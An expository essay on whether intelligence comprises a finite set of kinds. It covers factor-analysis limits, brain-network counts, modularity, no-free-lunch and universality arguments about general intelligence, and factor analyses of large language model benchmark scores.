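For three tests, the bound is one factor. Its three loadings and three specific variances are enough to reproduce the six numbers the tests provide, so three tests could hardly disprove Spearman's model. Twelve tests provide 78 numbers. Seven factors require 75 (12 + 84 − 21) and eight require 80, so 12 tests can support at most seven factors. Hampshire and his colleagues used an online battery of 12 tests, so this method could not have revealed eight abilities even if people have fifty. Looking for all 120 of Guilford's abilities in one analysis would require at least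 136 tests.

The Ledermann bound may be too generous. R Documentation's *Ledermann {IMIFA}* mentions an argument for a stricter limit of (*p* − 1)/2, rounded down, which would allow only five factors for 12 tests. Researchers can exceed the Ledermann bound if they make more assumptions. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras note that 12 tests could support up to 11 factors if the specific parts of all the tests have the same variance. But there is little reason to expect this of a vocabulary test and a reaction-time test.

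A model within the bound can still have too many factors. *Cover It Up! Bipartite Graphs Uncover Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2022) cites a proof from 1950 that if a model fits the data, infinitely many models with more factors fit too. Researchers therefore usually look for the smallest number of factors that fits well enough, by a standard they have to choose.

Carroll's last analyses show that the number of broad factors found can depend on which tests are used. McGrew reports that Carroll found eight broad factors besides g in a set of 16 tests, and nine in a set of 29. The ninth was a doubtful "language" factor that depended mostly on one test of writing speed. In 2003 he and McGrew analysed a set of 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. This set included more tests of spelling, reading and writing, and the doubtful factor became a clear reading-and-writing factor.

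McGrew analyzed the same 46 tests again in 2022 and got ten broad factors by dividing mental speed into two, one for simple tasks and one for schoolwork. But in two other models of the same data, the two speed factors were negatively correlated. He considered this untenable and merged them, which brought the total back to nine. So the count depended on the choice of model, even with the same people and tests.

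Still, the count rose slowly. Forty-six tests could support up to 36 factors under the Ledermann bound, and Carroll and McGrew found about ten, so the tests seem to fall into a modest number of groups. But all three sets came from editions of the Woodcock-Johnson battery, which was designed around the theories of Cattell, Horn and Carroll. Critics have called this circular. McGrew thinks the criticism is out of date, and cites an analysis of six batteries in which all but one of 66 tests fitted the theory's classification. That is good evidence about the tests psychologists normally use, but we can't infer from it how many more groups would appear if they tested cooking, singing and calming a frightened child.

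### Twenty brain networks or seventy?

Brain scans don't provide a natural count either. In *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks*, Ray, McKay and colleagues (2013) applied a statistical method to the results of 8,637 imaging experiments from the BrainMap database. The method groups brain areas into networks if they tend to be active in the same experiments. The team had to choose the number of networks in advance, so they tried every multiple of ten from 20 to 200, then compared 20 and 70 in detail.

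Two of the first 20 networks were artefacts. The researchers sorted the other 18 into four groups by the tasks associated with them, and then traced what became of each group when they asked for 70 networks:

| Group | Networks out of 20 | Networks out of 70 | What happened to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 3 | 9 | Stayed together |
| Movement and visuospatial tasks | 4 | 13 | Split into three |
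| Emotion and bodily sensation | 5 | 20 | Split into two |
| Other mental processes | 6 | 23 | Split into three |

The visual networks also split into smaller ones, but these were still associated with similar tasks. In the second group, grasping and finger tapping separated from tasks such as mental rotation. Someone might conclude from the 20 networks alone that spatial and bodily ability share a system, but from the 70 alone that they have different ones.

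Ray and colleagues chose 20 and 70 networks because the tasks fell into the clearest clusters at those numbers. On their measure of how well a tree of related tasks matched the data, 20 and 70 scored 0.51 and 0.52, compared with an average of 0.47. But the case for 70 is fragile. In the full database, 50 networks gave one of the worst scores, but when the researchers repeated the analysis on random subsets containing 90% of the experiments, the results were roughly level between 50 and 70.

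They do not claim that any one number is correct, and recommend looking at several. They also accept that different experiments could produce different networks. About 74% of the experiments in the database involved cognition and only 3% involved sensations from inside the body, so the program had far more data for finding divisions within cognition. Psychologists' choice of tests similarly affects which divisions they can find.

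Some boundaries may still be more natural than others. If a group of networks stays together whether researchers ask for 20 networks or 70, as the visual group did, its boundary is less likely to result from the number they chose.

### Effective dimensionality

A formula might seem to avoid these choices. Researchers can re-express a set of scores as new combinations that are uncorrelated with one another, beginning with the combination that captures the most variance. The variance of each combination is called an eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, the effective dimensionality is

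D = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + …)² / (*e*₁² + *e*₂² + …)

*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies the formula to a simulated circuit of 256 neurons. According to the paper, D is 1 if all the variance lies in one dimension and 5 if it is spread evenly over five dimensions.

The vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation tests correlate at 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35, which gives eigenvalues of about 1.88, 0.68 and 0.44. The eigenvalues add up to 3 and their squares add up to 4.19, so D is 3²/4.19, or about 2.1.

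But those correlations came from a model with one common factor. D is greater than 1 because each test also has a specific part, which adds variance in other directions. Thomson's model has thousands of small causes but produces the same correlations and therefore the same D, so D doesn't measure the number of causes.

D also depends on how many tests there are. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* gives an equivalent formula in terms of variances and squared covariances. If *p* tests in standard units all correlate with one another at *r*, this formula simplifies to

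D = *p* / (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*²)

If every correlation were 0.29, the average in Carroll's data, the effective dimensionality D would be 2.6 for three tests, 6.2 for 12 and 9.6 for 46, and it would approach 11.9 as the number of tests grew. In every case, a single common factor would explain all the correlations. Effective dimensionality is a reasonable description of how widely scores are spread, but treating it as a count of abilities could give ten abilities when one factor is enough to explain the correlations.

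### Reading as a new ability

Learning and culture might be unable to add new abilities, even if nobody can agree on how many there are. Reading is a good test of this. Writing is little more than 5,000 years old, and most people could not read until the last two centuries. That is too little time, and too few readers, for a brain system for reading to have evolved.

Readers nevertheless have a specialised brain area. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen have studied the visual word form area, a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to words in a script the person can read. Its location is nearly the same in readers of English, Hebrew and Chinese. Damage to this area, or to its connections, can leave people able to speak, understand speech and write but unable to read, sometimes even what they have just written.

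Dehaene and Cohen proposed in 2007 that this happens through neuronal recycling. A cultural skill takes over brain circuits that evolved for a similar purpose, and the original properties of those circuits limit what people can learn and how easily. Reading uses part of the system for recognising objects and faces, in a region that handles fine detail and is well connected to the language network. This would explain why the reading area is in the same place in so many people.

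The theory also explains why children who are learning to read often confuse *b* and *d*. The visual system tends to treat an object and its mirror image as the same thing, which helps people recognise a cup whichever way the handle points. Children have to overcome this tendency to tell the two letters apart.

If reading takes over existing circuits, it might also weaken what they did before. In 2010 Dehaene and his colleagues reported on brain scans of 63 adults, some of whom had never learned to read or had learned only as adults. In better readers, the visual word form area responded more strongly to written words and slightly less to faces. But a later study, which followed ten children through their first year of reading lessons, found that words mostly took over tissue that did not yet respond strongly to any one category. So reading may often use spare capacity without displacing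 another ability.

Cathy Price and Joseph Devlin pointed out in 2003 that the area is also active when people do things other than read, such as name pictures. Some patients who lose the ability to read are also slow to recognise complicated images. It is therefore safer to call the area largely specialised for reading than a module that does nothing else.

Test scores also support treating reading as a distinct ability. Reading and writing formed one factor in the 46-test analysis and are one of the 16 broad abilities listed in *Giftedness*. Psychologists' list therefore already includes an ability that nobody could have had 6,000 years ago.

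Gardner could answer that reading, like chess, is a domain and not an intelligence. That would keep his list closed but weaken his evidence from brain damage. An injury can remove the ability to read and leave other abilities intact, so losing an ability this way doesn't show that it is an inborn intelligence rather than a learned skill.

### A fixed set of innate systems

A closed list is more plausible for the abilities babies begin with. Spelke argues that infants have a few evolved systems of core knowledge, many of which other animals share. In 2007 she and Katherine Kinzler described four, for objects, the actions of other beings, number and the geometry of the surroundings. They also suggested a fifth, for recognising potential social partners. By 2022 Spelke's list had six: objects, places, numbers, shapes, agents (beings that act on purpose) and social beings.

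Researchers can tell some of these systems apart by their limits. In one experiment, infants aged 10 to 12 months watched someone put crackers one at a time into two containers, then crawled to one. They usually preferred two crackers to one and three to two, but chose two and four about equally often. In another experiment, six-month-olds who had become bored with pictures of eight dots noticed a change to 16 dots, but not to 12. Four crackers are twice as many as two, just as 16 dots are twice as many as eight, yet infants responded only to the difference in dots. This makes sense if infants track up to about three separate objects with one system and estimate larger quantities with another.

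Unlike factor analysis, these experiments can reveal a system that works equally well in everybody. But babies can't explain their behaviour, so a baby who looks longer at 16 dots might be responding to number or to some simpler visual difference that the researchers failed to remove. Spelke's list, like the others, has grown with further research.

A fixed set of innate systems would not determine which abilities adults have. In 2004 Pierre Pica, Dehaene and their colleagues reported on the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people whose language has number words only up to about five. Mundurukú speakers could approximately compare and add large groups of dots about as well as French adults. They did much worse at exact subtraction with numbers above four or five. So the innate sense of number seems to be enough for estimating, but exact arithmetic with larger numbers requires something more, which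 people probably get from counting words or other cultural tools.

### Several internal languages

In 2022 Dehaene and his colleagues offered a different account of how new abilities arise. They proposed that people have several internal languages for subjects such as mathematics, music and shape. These languages use different brain circuits from those used for natural languages such as English. Each has a small set of basic symbols and a way of combining them into short mental programs, which can become parts of longer ones.

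Someone who hears the tones high, high, low, low, high, high, low, low could remember eight separate tones, but "two high, two low, then repeat" would be easier. If people store sequences as programs like this one, the difficulty of a sequence should depend on the length of its shortest program as well as on the number of tones, and experiments have found that it does.

Dehaene's group tested the idea for shapes by showing people six four-sided figures, one of which was different. People found the odd one more easily when the figures were regular, such as squares or rectangles, than when they had no parallel sides, equal sides or right angles. French adults, French kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling all showed this pattern. Baboons learned to pick the odd one out among other kinds of pictures, but regularity did not help them in the same way. The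 researchers concluded that humans, unlike baboons, describe shapes with symbols.

The results are good evidence that people compress what they see and hear, but weaker evidence that they use several languages to do it. A single system for writing mental programs might work on tones in one task and angles in another. To show that the languages are separate, researchers would need something like a double dissociation between using structure in shapes and using it in melodies.

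Under the proposal, people could have only a few internal languages, each with few symbols, and still combine those symbols into new programs without end. Anyone counting abilities would have to decide whether a new program is a new kind of ability or another use of an old one.

### Which senses of "finite" survive?

Of the four senses of "finite", only the trivial one, that a brain has a finite number of parts, is beyond dispute. Nobody has good grounds for asserting the strongest one, that a written list of kinds is complete. Guilford, Gardner, Spelke and the researchers behind CHC theory have all had to add to their lists.

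The claim that intelligence consists of a small set of kinds with natural boundaries is partly right. The language network has a fairly clear boundary, and the infant systems for tracking objects and estimating quantities may have fairly clear boundaries too. But these systems cover only part of the mind, so the total number of kinds still depends on which tests psychologists choose, how many networks they ask a program to find and how finely they divide skills such as mental speed.

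If the list includes every ability that has its own specialised brain area, or that an injury can remove while sparing the rest, then it has already grown to include reading. Defenders of step 3 could keep it closed by including only the systems that evolution supplies, but engineers who built all of those would not yet have a machine that could read or do exact arithmetic.

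## Can a mind made of a finite set of specialised parts be general?

A mind made of a finite set of specialised parts can be general, if "general" means able to handle a very wide range of tasks. A computer needs only a few kinds of simple part to carry out any computation, provided it has enough memory and time. In practice memory and time are limited, and no learner does well on every conceivable problem. These limits still allow a machine to match people at everything people do, though some researchers conclude from them that neither people nor machines can have general intelligence.

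### Modules and a central system

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists the nine features he gave them. A module specialises in one kind of input, works fast, runs whether or not the person wants it to, and breaks down in characteristic ways. It is also "informationally encapsulated", meaning it can't use most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

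Fodor thought that people decide what to believe differently. To work out whether your neighbour is at home, you might consider the car in the drive, the smell of onions, and the fact that he plays bridge on Tuesdays. Almost any belief could matter, so Fodor concluded that a central system must be able to draw on all of them. He was pessimistic about explaining how it finds the few relevant beliefs without checking the rest. Still, the mind he describes has a general system alongside its specialised ones, so it doesn't support step 4, the denial of general intelligence.

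The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby disagreed with Jerry Fodor about the mind's central systems. According to Barrett and Kurzban's *Modularity in Cognition*, Cosmides, Tooby and others proposed that many or most of the mind's systems are modular, including those for reasoning, judgment and decision making. Philosophers call this view massive modularity.

Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and people have to turn over only the cards that could break it. Most people fail to choose the correct cards, A and 7. Many more succeed if the cards describe four drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, although the logic is the same. Cosmides concluded that people have a specialised system for detecting cheats.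 But the drinking version may be easier just because it is more obvious what would break the rule.

Fodor designed his definition of a module for input systems such as vision and touch. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who defends massive modularity, accepts that the definition needs a lot of changes before it can cover systems that form new beliefs or desires. He complains that some philosophers still use the original version to attack more ambitious theories. The complaint is fair, but a looser definition also makes massive modularity a weaker claim. If any part of the mind with its own job counts as a module, hardly anyone would deny that the mind consists of modules.

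### Combining what the modules produce

Carruthers identifies the flexibility of human thought as the main challenge to massive modularity. People can combine ideas about colour, distance, money and a relative's feelings when deciding where to hang a picture. If each module processes only information about its own subject, something has to bring their outputs together.

He answers that much of this happens through language. A sentence can contain words for things from different subjects, so the language system can join the outputs of several modules in one thought. The main evidence comes from experiments in which people saw an object hidden in a corner of a rectangular room and then turned round until they lost their bearings. The shape of the room narrowed the search to two opposite corners, and a coloured wall showed which was right. Young children tended to ignore the colour. Adults used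 it, but not while repeating a recorded speech aloud, which kept their language system busy. Adults who clapped out a rhythm instead could still use the colour.

However, fish and monkeys, which have no language, have combined information about a coloured wall and the shape of a room in similar experiments. Collin Rice (2011), in *Massive Modularity, Content Integration, and Language*, argues that the evidence doesn't support Carruthers's claim on either of two readings, and that the combining happens outside the language system. Some people with severe aphasia can still plan and reason about causes, which is another difficulty for the claim. Carruthers, in *Author's Response*, makes the claim only for some kinds of thinking, so these cases don't refute it outright, but they suggest that language is at most one of several ways to combine ideas.

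Massive modularity doesn't require a single system that combines the modules' outputs. Modules could pass results directly to one another, or store them where other modules can read them. But if one system does use every module's output on every problem, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count as general. In either case, a person made of modules could think about a very wide range of things.

### The case that people are not general

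The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that the range of human abilities is wide enough to be called general. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), he imagines a company demonstrating a new AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or remember a phone number. The company explains that the AI is human-level and that most people can't do these things either.

He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail this test because they can't do some tasks, at least without computers. His examples include recovering a password from the sound of typing and predicting someone's sex from a photograph of their retina, both of which specialised programs can do. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who points out that people are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of points but bad at finding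 the longest, where they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next.

Under this definition, an agent is not general if any other agent can learn even one useful skill that the first can't. Yampolskiy accepts this and concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. His conclusion follows from the definition, but we can't infer from it whether engineers can build a machine with a human's range of abilities.

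Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made a similar case for years. In an interview with Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he called humans "extremely specialised" and said that computers are much better at planning routes, playing chess and solving equations. He thinks people feel general because they can only imagine problems they can understand.

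In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) develop the chess example, arguing that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards; programs that play far better are not especially hard to write. They conclude that people adapt very well, but only within the range of tasks evolution prepared them for.

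Carlsen's defeats show that people play far below the best possible chess, but not that their abilities are narrow. A decathlete would lose to a specialist in each of the ten events and still have a wider range than any of them. Chess is also an odd example of a skill outside the human range, since people invented it and millions have learned it. Evolution didn't prepare anyone specifically for reading, organic chemistry or tax law either. If the range of tasks evolution prepared us for includes these, staying within it is not much of a restriction.

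### Counting the possible tasks

There is also a mathematical argument that people can do only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Suppose a task is to answer yes or no to each pattern of ten on-off switches. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns. A task specifies the right answer to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tasks.

Suppose that 1,000 bits (zeros or ones) completely specify how a system behaves. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to set those bits, so such systems can perform at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the tasks without error. That is at most one task in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million.

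This fraction understates the system's ability because it counts only perfect performance. A system that used its 1,000 bits to store the right answers for 1,000 patterns and guessed the other 24 would get about 1,012 of the 1,024 answers right on any of the tasks. With 20 switches, though, there are more than a million patterns. A thousand stored answers would cover less than 0.1% of them, so on most tasks the system would do hardly better than chance.

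Brains face the same limit. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Even if each could store ten bits, no brain could be set up to perform every possible task with 50 switches, because that would require 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 1,126 trillion.

The counting argument is correct, but it applies to every finite computer as well as to every brain, so we can't use it to decide whether a machine could be more general than a person, or whether a person is more general than a rat. Almost all the tasks counted are arbitrary lists of yeses and noes that nobody would want to learn. Very few have a pattern, as "say yes if at least six switches are on" does.

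### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems extend the argument to learning. David Wolpert proved a version for learning from examples, and in 1997 he and William Macready published one for optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem.

A small example shows how the learning version works. Three on-off switches have eight patterns. Suppose each pattern has a right answer, yes or no, and a learner has seen the answers to six and must predict the other two. Four possible tasks fit what it has seen, one for each way of filling in the missing answers. Whatever the learner predicts for either pattern, it is right in two of these tasks and wrong in the other two. So if we give every task equal weight, all learners average 50% on the unseen patterns, including one that always predicts the opposite of what the most obvious rule predicts.

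In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that these theorems rule out a completely general intelligence, because any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. Goldfeder and colleagues add that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each one approaches zero. But a system doesn't have to prepare for every task in advance. It can learn a task when it meets it, as a person might learn Portuguese only after moving to Lisbon.

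The theorem depends on giving every task equal weight, an objection Chollet makes in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. The laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, so the tasks that come up in it are not a random sample of all possible tasks. For example, nearby points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and a learner that expects this will do much better than chance on photographs. It would do badly in a world where the opposite was true, but that doesn't affect how well it does in ours. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly says in a conversation published as Hassabis and Manyika (2026) that most things in nature have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time.

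An AI can't escape the theorems by containing many algorithms and choosing among them, as Yampolskiy thinks it could, because the algorithms and the rule for choosing among them form a larger algorithm, to which the theorems also apply. But an AI doesn't need to escape them if the tasks it will meet have patterns it can exploit.

### Universal machines

Hassabis and LeCun argued in December 2025 about whether intelligence can be general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing it with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he considers a system general if its architecture could, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time,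 memory and data. He called both the human brain and today's large AI models "approximate Turing Machines".

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. Turing showed that one such machine, now called a universal machine, can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that machine.

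Very few kinds of part are enough to build something similar. A NAND gate is an electronic component with two inputs that outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Sending the same signal to both inputs reverses it, which gives NOT. Reversing the gate's output gives AND, and reversing both of its inputs gives OR. An engineer can combine these three operations into a circuit for any of the 2¹⁰²⁴ tasks with ten switches, so she needs only NAND gates. If she also has enough memory, she can build a computer that runs any program.

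A computer built entirely from NAND gates shows that a finite set of specialised parts can produce general ability. Each gate does one trivial job, yet the whole computer can do anything that any other computer can. We therefore can't infer how many kinds of task a mind can perform from how many kinds of part it has. Even a universal machine can't do everything, though. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

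Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither universal nor general intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and argue that even if it is, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their doubt seems misplaced, because someone with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program by hand, and Turing based his machine on human clerks doing calculations. Their argument about limited resources is much stronger.

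### Speed and the cost of learning

A clerk who did one operation a second without sleeping would need more than 31 years to do what a computer performing a billion operations a second does in one second. The clerk could in principle play chess exactly as the best program does, but would not live long enough to finish the opening.

General methods often have the same problem. LeCun describes the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the 1950s. The program was meant to solve any problem by searching through possible solutions until it found one that passed a test. But the number of possibilities usually grows too fast for this to work. For example, there are 181,440 different round trips through ten cities and about 61 million billion through 20. A computer that checked a billion trips a second would need nearly two years to find the shortest trip through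 20 cities. Mathematicians have nevertheless found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of points, using methods that take advantage of the structure of this particular problem.

Universality also doesn't determine how many examples a system must see before it learns. Suppose a task has ten switches, and each setting of them has a yes-or-no answer. A learner that knows nothing about the task has to see all 1,024 answers, because each could be yes or no regardless of the others. If it already knows that the answer depends on just one switch and is yes when that switch is on, four well-chosen settings are enough to identify the switch. Specialised assumptions like this one make learning fast, but they make it slow or impossible when they are wrong.

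In an example quoted by Yampolskiy, LeCun imagines cutting the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres per eye, and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. He thinks that even an infant would never learn to see as well after this, because the visual cortex has a built-in assumption that neighbouring fibres carry signals from neighbouring points, which would now be wrong. No information has been lost, and a computer program could probably recover the original order by noting which fibres tend to be active together. If he is right about the infant, the right program could learn a task that a human visual system could not, even though that system is made of neurons that can in principle compute almost anything.

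Hassabis and LeCun largely agree about the facts. Both think finite systems have to specialise, and LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. They disagree about whether "general" should describe what a system could do with unlimited resources or what it can do with the resources it has. The second meaning is more useful for predicting what an AI will be able to do next year.

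Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they measure by how fast a system learns new tasks. Such a system could adapt to outperform people at anything people can do, and could learn useful tasks that people can't, though they admit they haven't defined "useful". They present this as an alternative to generality, but a system that met their definition would have a wider range than any human being. They also argue that the AI that predicts how proteins fold shouldn't be the one that does our laundry. Yet they allow that one system might do both well if it sent each job to a specialised part of itself, and that system would be general.

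### Weighting tasks by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that avoids giving every task equal weight. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a game or a maze. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

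Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Suppose one environment needs a program of 10 bits and another needs 20. Their weights are about 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000. An agent that gets half the possible reward in the first environment and none in the second scores about 500 times as high as an agent that gets all the reward in the second and none in the first.

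This largely answers the counting argument. A rule such as "say yes if at least six switches are on" has a short program, while an arbitrary list of 1,024 answers usually has no program much shorter than the list itself. People do very badly on arbitrary lists, but each one has almost no weight. An agent also earns credit under the formula for doing well in many environments, without having to be strong in all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as unfeasible because no finite system could be good at everything computable. That would be a good objection to making a perfect score the goal, but one agent can still score higher than another.

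The measure has more serious problems. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, since an environment may be simple to describe in one language and complicated in another. And the measure leaves out much of what people want from intelligence because it ignores computing time. An agent that thinks for a million years before each move can score as well as one that answers immediately.

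### Can a machine be smarter than people?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, uses the variety of minds to argue against the idea of superhuman AI. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay in The Technium, he writes that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no human could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He expects AIs to vary in the same way, each better than us in some ways and worse in others.

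When Kelly writes that "dimensions of intelligence are not infinite", he means that each dimension has a limit, as he thinks temperature does, not that the list of abilities is finite. He allows that there may be hundreds of dimensions, and says that these would produce "uncountable varieties of mind". He is loosely right about the variety, since a hundred abilities with just two levels each would give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or more than a million trillion trillion. So Kelly offers no support for the view that there are only a few kinds of intelligence.

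He also asks why humans couldn't already be at the limit. For some abilities we clearly aren't, since chess programs and, as he says himself, pocket calculators beat everyone.

The computer scientist Ed Felten answers Kelly's main argument in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. A baseball centre fielder needs several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Felten points out that all major-league centre fielders are far better at the job than he is, because they are better at every one of those skills. A machine could be smarter than people in the same way, even if intelligence has many dimensions.

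Felten is right that a comparison across many dimensions can still be meaningful, but a clear winner is less common. If we compared two random people on eight unrelated abilities, the chance that one would be better at all eight is only 1 in 128. Otherwise, we would have to decide how much each ability matters to pick a winner. But engineers don't choose machines at random, and they can keep working on whatever a machine does badly. Felten expects machines to overtake us gradually, in one dimension after another.

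A commenter on his post asked whether we know the component skills of intelligence as well as we know those of a centre fielder. This is a better objection than Kelly's. Without a complete list of these skills, nobody could confirm that a machine had surpassed people in every kind of ability, even if it had.

Kelly also argues that because engineers always face trade-offs, a machine that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist, just as a Swiss Army knife is a poor saw. That may be true if the two have the same resources. But a general machine could surpass people without beating the best specialised machines. A modern family car is a compromise between speed, comfort and cost, and it would still easily beat a racing car from 1900.

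### Specialists against generalists

Stuart Armstrong took trade-offs more seriously in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). He thought general intelligence was possible, but suspected that researchers had overestimated how likely it was. Computers had learned to play chess, win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and drive cars without general intelligence, so perhaps specialised systems would always be much easier to build.

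He illustrated this with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored up to 100, and multiplied the scores to calculate an AI's power. Suppose AIs with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised AI is the strongest.

The obvious solution is to connect several specialists. Armstrong supposed that they might combine badly, so that joining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) would give only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, less than either specialist had alone. If they combined perfectly, they would score (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. His conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on how well the parts work together, which is the same problem that Carruthers faces with mental modules.

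In the comments, one reader pointed out that there is already a mathematically optimal method for combining different predictions of the same thing. The reply was that the hard part is connecting different skills, such as those of a social program and a stock-market predictor. Another reader suggested that the closest thing to a general intelligence module might be one that acquires skills by building new specialised modules. A mind with such a module could start with a fixed set of parts and add abilities as it needed them.

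Human history offers some evidence against Armstrong's view. People have become chemical engineers and programmers, although evolution never produced a species specialised for either job. One commenter argued that this would be hard to explain if building a specialist were usually better than letting a general intelligence specialise. Armstrong replied that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot, but if so, a modest amount of general ability is already very valuable.

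In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander defends the word "intelligence" by comparing it with "strength". Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing and wrestling, and it is convenient to have one word for all of this. The word is useful even though nobody can say whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might be better at some of these things and worse at others. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, even if there is no answer to whether he is more intelligent than Beethoven.

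Words like these are useful only if the abilities they cover tend to go together. Alexander says that verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, almost as strongly as the grip strengths of a person's two hands (0.76). This makes intelligence look more unified than it is, since the average correlation in Carroll's much broader collection of tests was only 0.29. But weaker correlations can still be enough to make such words useful.

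He extends the comparison to machines, noting that GPT-4 does better than GPT-2 on both parts of the SAT. That is a reason to use the same word for machines, but the correlations among human abilities can't show that the word will always fit them. People have the same body plan, go through childhood and usually get some schooling. Any of these might make their abilities correlate, and an engineer could build a machine with none of them.

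## Do AI systems have one general ability or several?

Abilities correlate even more strongly in AI models than in people. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and a single factor accounts for most of the differences in their scores. But much of that factor reflects how large and how recent the models are. Researchers have found both specialised parts and parts that serve many tasks within individual networks.

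### Models as test-takers

Researchers apply factor analysis to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this analogy mathematical, not cognitive. The calculation is the same whether people or models took the tests, so a general factor in models' scores doesn't show that they think as people do.

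Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the performance of 29 LLMs on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, which they believed was the first study of this kind. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Larger models tended to do better on all three, though size mattered more for some than for others.

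In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call this factor general achievement because they thought the tests mostly measured acquired knowledge and provided little evidence of fluid reasoning.

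More recent studies have also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or require models to use software tools. Only 96 entries had scores on all 12, and some were the same model set to reason for different lengths of time. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component (the combination of scores that captures the most variance) accounted for 79%.

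These percentages are much higher than the 35% or so that Stankov estimated for people. If *p* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p*

For 12 tests, a correlation of 0.79 between each pair means the first principal component explains 81% of the variance, close to Zhu's result. The average correlation of 0.29 in Carroll's human data gives 35%. So stronger correlations are enough to explain the difference.

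Researchers still disagree about how many factors to keep:

| Study | Models | Tasks | Factors | How the researchers chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Comparison with random data |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general | Test of a structure planned in advance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Size of each factor, and 85% of variance covered |
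| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | Comparison with random data |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Comparison with random data |

Maimon and colleagues kept every factor that accounted for more variance than a single task does. This rule can keep too many factors, because even unrelated scores will correlate slightly by chance. A stricter method, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than a factor from random scores usually would.

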